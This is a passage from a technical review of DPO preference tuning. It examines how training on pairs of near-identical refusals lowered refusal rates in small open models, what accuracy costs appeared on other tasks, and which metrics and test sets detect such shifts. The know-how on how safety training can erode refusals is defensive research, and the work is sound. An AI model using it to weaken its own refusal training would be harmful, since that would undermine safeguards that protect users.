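In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the quality of the preferred responses matters most. When they held the preferred responses fixed and varied the quality of the dispreferred ones, performance changed little. When they instead held the dispreferred responses fixed, better preferred responses consistently produced better models. The same happened when they kept the quality gap between the two constant.

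Their theory describes where DPO would end up with unlimited data. If $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the distributions of preferred and dispreferred responses, and the two responses in each pair are independent draws from them, the best policy is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A response gains weight if it is more common among the preferred responses than among the dispreferred ones. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 80% of the time, and two of its responses are compared, where a refusal is always preferred to a harmful answer. The preferred response is then a refusal 96% of the time and the dispreferred response is a refusal 64% of the time, a ratio of 1.5. Harmful answers are preferred 4% of the time and dispreferred 36% of the time, a ratio of 0.11. The formula raises the refusal rate from 80% to about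 98% with $\beta = 1$, and to practically 100% with $\beta = 0.1$.

The independence assumption is wrong here, because a harmful answer can be preferred only over another harmful answer. Correcting the assumption would favour refusals even more. The labels in the SORRY-Bench experiment therefore strongly favoured refusing, yet the models became less likely to refuse. The experiment should have succeeded with unlimited data and a model that could set each response's probability separately, but it used one pair per prompt and a network that shares its weights across responses.

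The failure also shows that good preferred responses are not enough. In most of the pairs the preferred response was a refusal, which is what the developers wanted, and the models still got worse. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this when they note that DPO has nothing to learn from if the preferred and dispreferred distributions are nearly the same. In practice the outcome can be worse than that, because training on near-identical responses can make both less likely.

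The advice to use better preferred responses has other limits. Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a model to write much better answers than the preferred ones it was trained on. But Geng and colleagues improved Llama models with preferred answers from weaker models, so a consistent difference in quality between preferred and rejected answers can sometimes make up for mediocre examples.

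Good responses missing from the training data are another problem. Pan and colleagues point out that DPO has no term that directly raises their probability, so any increase has to come from generalisation.

Some pairs also affect training more than others. In Sasaki and Sato's runs on 1,000 pairs, the 10% of pairs with the most influence on GPT-2 accounted for about 11% of the total training weight at first and 40% to 44% after 1,000 epochs. DPO keeps giving more weight to pairs whose margins remain small. Pairs of refusals in nearly the same words are hard to separate, so their share of the training weight could grow over a long run. Nobody seems to have tested this on refusal data, and the SORRY-Bench models trained for only one epoch.

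### Other behaviour after preference tuning

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) offers a warning about the SFT term. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about company filings, using a form of DPO that averages over tokens and adds an SFT term. The preferred responses kept roughly their initial likelihood, and more than 96% of the growth in the margin came from dispreferred responses becoming less likely, so there was no displacement by the usual standard. Yuan then tested the model on three tasks, each with 160 prompts, and repeated the training with eight random seeds.

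| Task | Covered by the preference pairs? | Change in accuracy | Log-probability of correct answers, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details from a filing | no | −0.55 points | −0.15 |
| Writing a tool call | yes | −3.52 points | −1.04 |
| Sorting a question into one of five classes | no | −30 points | −1.47 |

Keeping the preferred responses likely did not protect the sorting task, whose correct answers became about four times less likely per token. The main explanation Yuan suggests is that the task's very short answers were least like the long ones favoured in training, but three tasks are too few to confirm this. The study had no run without the SFT term, so it can't show whether the term reduced the damage. It also did not include refusals.

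*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* found that the same kind of SFT term gave a large gain on maths problems like those in its training data. The two results are compatible, because an SFT term keeps the answers it trains on likely but does not guarantee this for other answers.

Refusals can also become less common when the preference data have nothing to do with safety. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied DPO with preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, to two versions of a model that differed only in the last stretch of their pretraining data. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell by 9.1 percentage points in one version and 6.8 in the other. This doesn't show that displacement was the cause, because people who compare chatbots may prefer compliant answers, and the models may have learned that preference.

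DPO also often improves behaviour on new prompts. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) measured how often models give advice that loses sight of the user's goal. The paper calls this goal displacement, which is different from likelihood displacement. For the open model OLMo-2, the rate fell from 24.8% after SFT to 9.6% after DPO. One of the four groups of prompts showed no improvement, but the overall gain was far too large to be due to chance. Results like this are evidence against any general claim that DPO fails to carry over to new prompts.

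The record is worse on maths and reasoning. Chen and colleagues' paper on ComPO cites four earlier works in which DPO lowered performance on such tasks, a loss that NCA mostly avoided.

### Larger and newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the SORRY-Bench experiment on a larger or newer model. The closest repeat, by Luo and colleagues, used the same small Gemma model and found a much smaller drop. Other groups have reproduced the falling likelihoods. For example, Pipano and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback for four epochs and found that all ten preferred responses they tracked became steadily less likely, but they did not test refusals in that experiment.

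The established result covers only two open models from 2024, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, trained with DPO on a few hundred pairs of their own responses. This training sharply lowered their refusal rates, and choosing pairs with clearly different responses prevented the drop.

This may happen in frontier systems, but that is conjecture. It is a concern partly because pairs in which both answers are refusals become more common as models get better at refusing. If a model refuses 99% of the time, about 98% of its pairs will be two refusals. A developer who kept these pairs and used a reward model to choose the preferred refusal in each would repeat the experiment with less contrast in the data.

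There are also reasons to expect less trouble. Large developers usually train on a mixture of data, where clearer pairs could outweigh the ties. In reinforcement learning, a simple score for refusing would not change the model when every sampled response refuses, because all the samples would have the same score. Developers would also be unlikely to overlook a fall in the refusal rate from 74% to 33%, since they routinely test refusals before releasing a model. They could much more easily miss a small change in a behaviour that nobody tests, but there is no public evidence about how often that happens.

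### What to measure

A developer needs to measure at least two things on prompts held out from training. One is the log-probability of the preferred responses, compared with their log-probability under the reference model. The other is the share of sampled responses in each category of behaviour, before and after training.

Either measurement can mislead without the other. Judged by log-probabilities alone, the run on the filtered 5% of pairs would have looked like a failure, although refusals had increased. In Yuan's study, the likelihood of the preferred responses held steady, which would have suggested that training had gone well, but accuracy on one task dropped by 30 points. Log-probabilities take little compute and can warn that probability has shifted, but finding out where it went requires sampling.

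Tests of refusal behaviour should sort responses into at least three categories: refusals, harmful answers and nonsense. Nonsense needs its own category because a collapsed model neither refuses nor helps, and a judge that checks only for harmful content might count its output as safe. The rules for sorting responses also need care. In Yuan's extraction task, accuracy appeared to collapse to 61.6% partway through training when scoring required an exact match. Nearly all the apparent errors were harmless differences, such as "1" for "Item 1", and accuracy was 98.8% once the scoring allowed for them.

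The test prompts should come from the training distribution, from paraphrases and translations that test the same behaviour, and from tasks that the preference data don't cover. Prompts from the training distribution would have revealed the SORRY-Bench failure, and tasks outside the preference data revealed the one in Yuan's study. Paraphrases and translations matter because implicit rewards are weakest on them.

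Small test sets make it hard to tell a real change in refusal rate from noise. With 65 prompts, one response each and a refusal rate of 75%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a drop of 5 points could easily be noise. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 1.4 points. Drawing several responses per prompt helps less than adding prompts, because responses to the same prompt tend to be similar.

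Sampling at several points during training is also worthwhile, because a single test could have missed or exaggerated the brief shift to "Yes" in the one-token experiments, depending on when training stopped.
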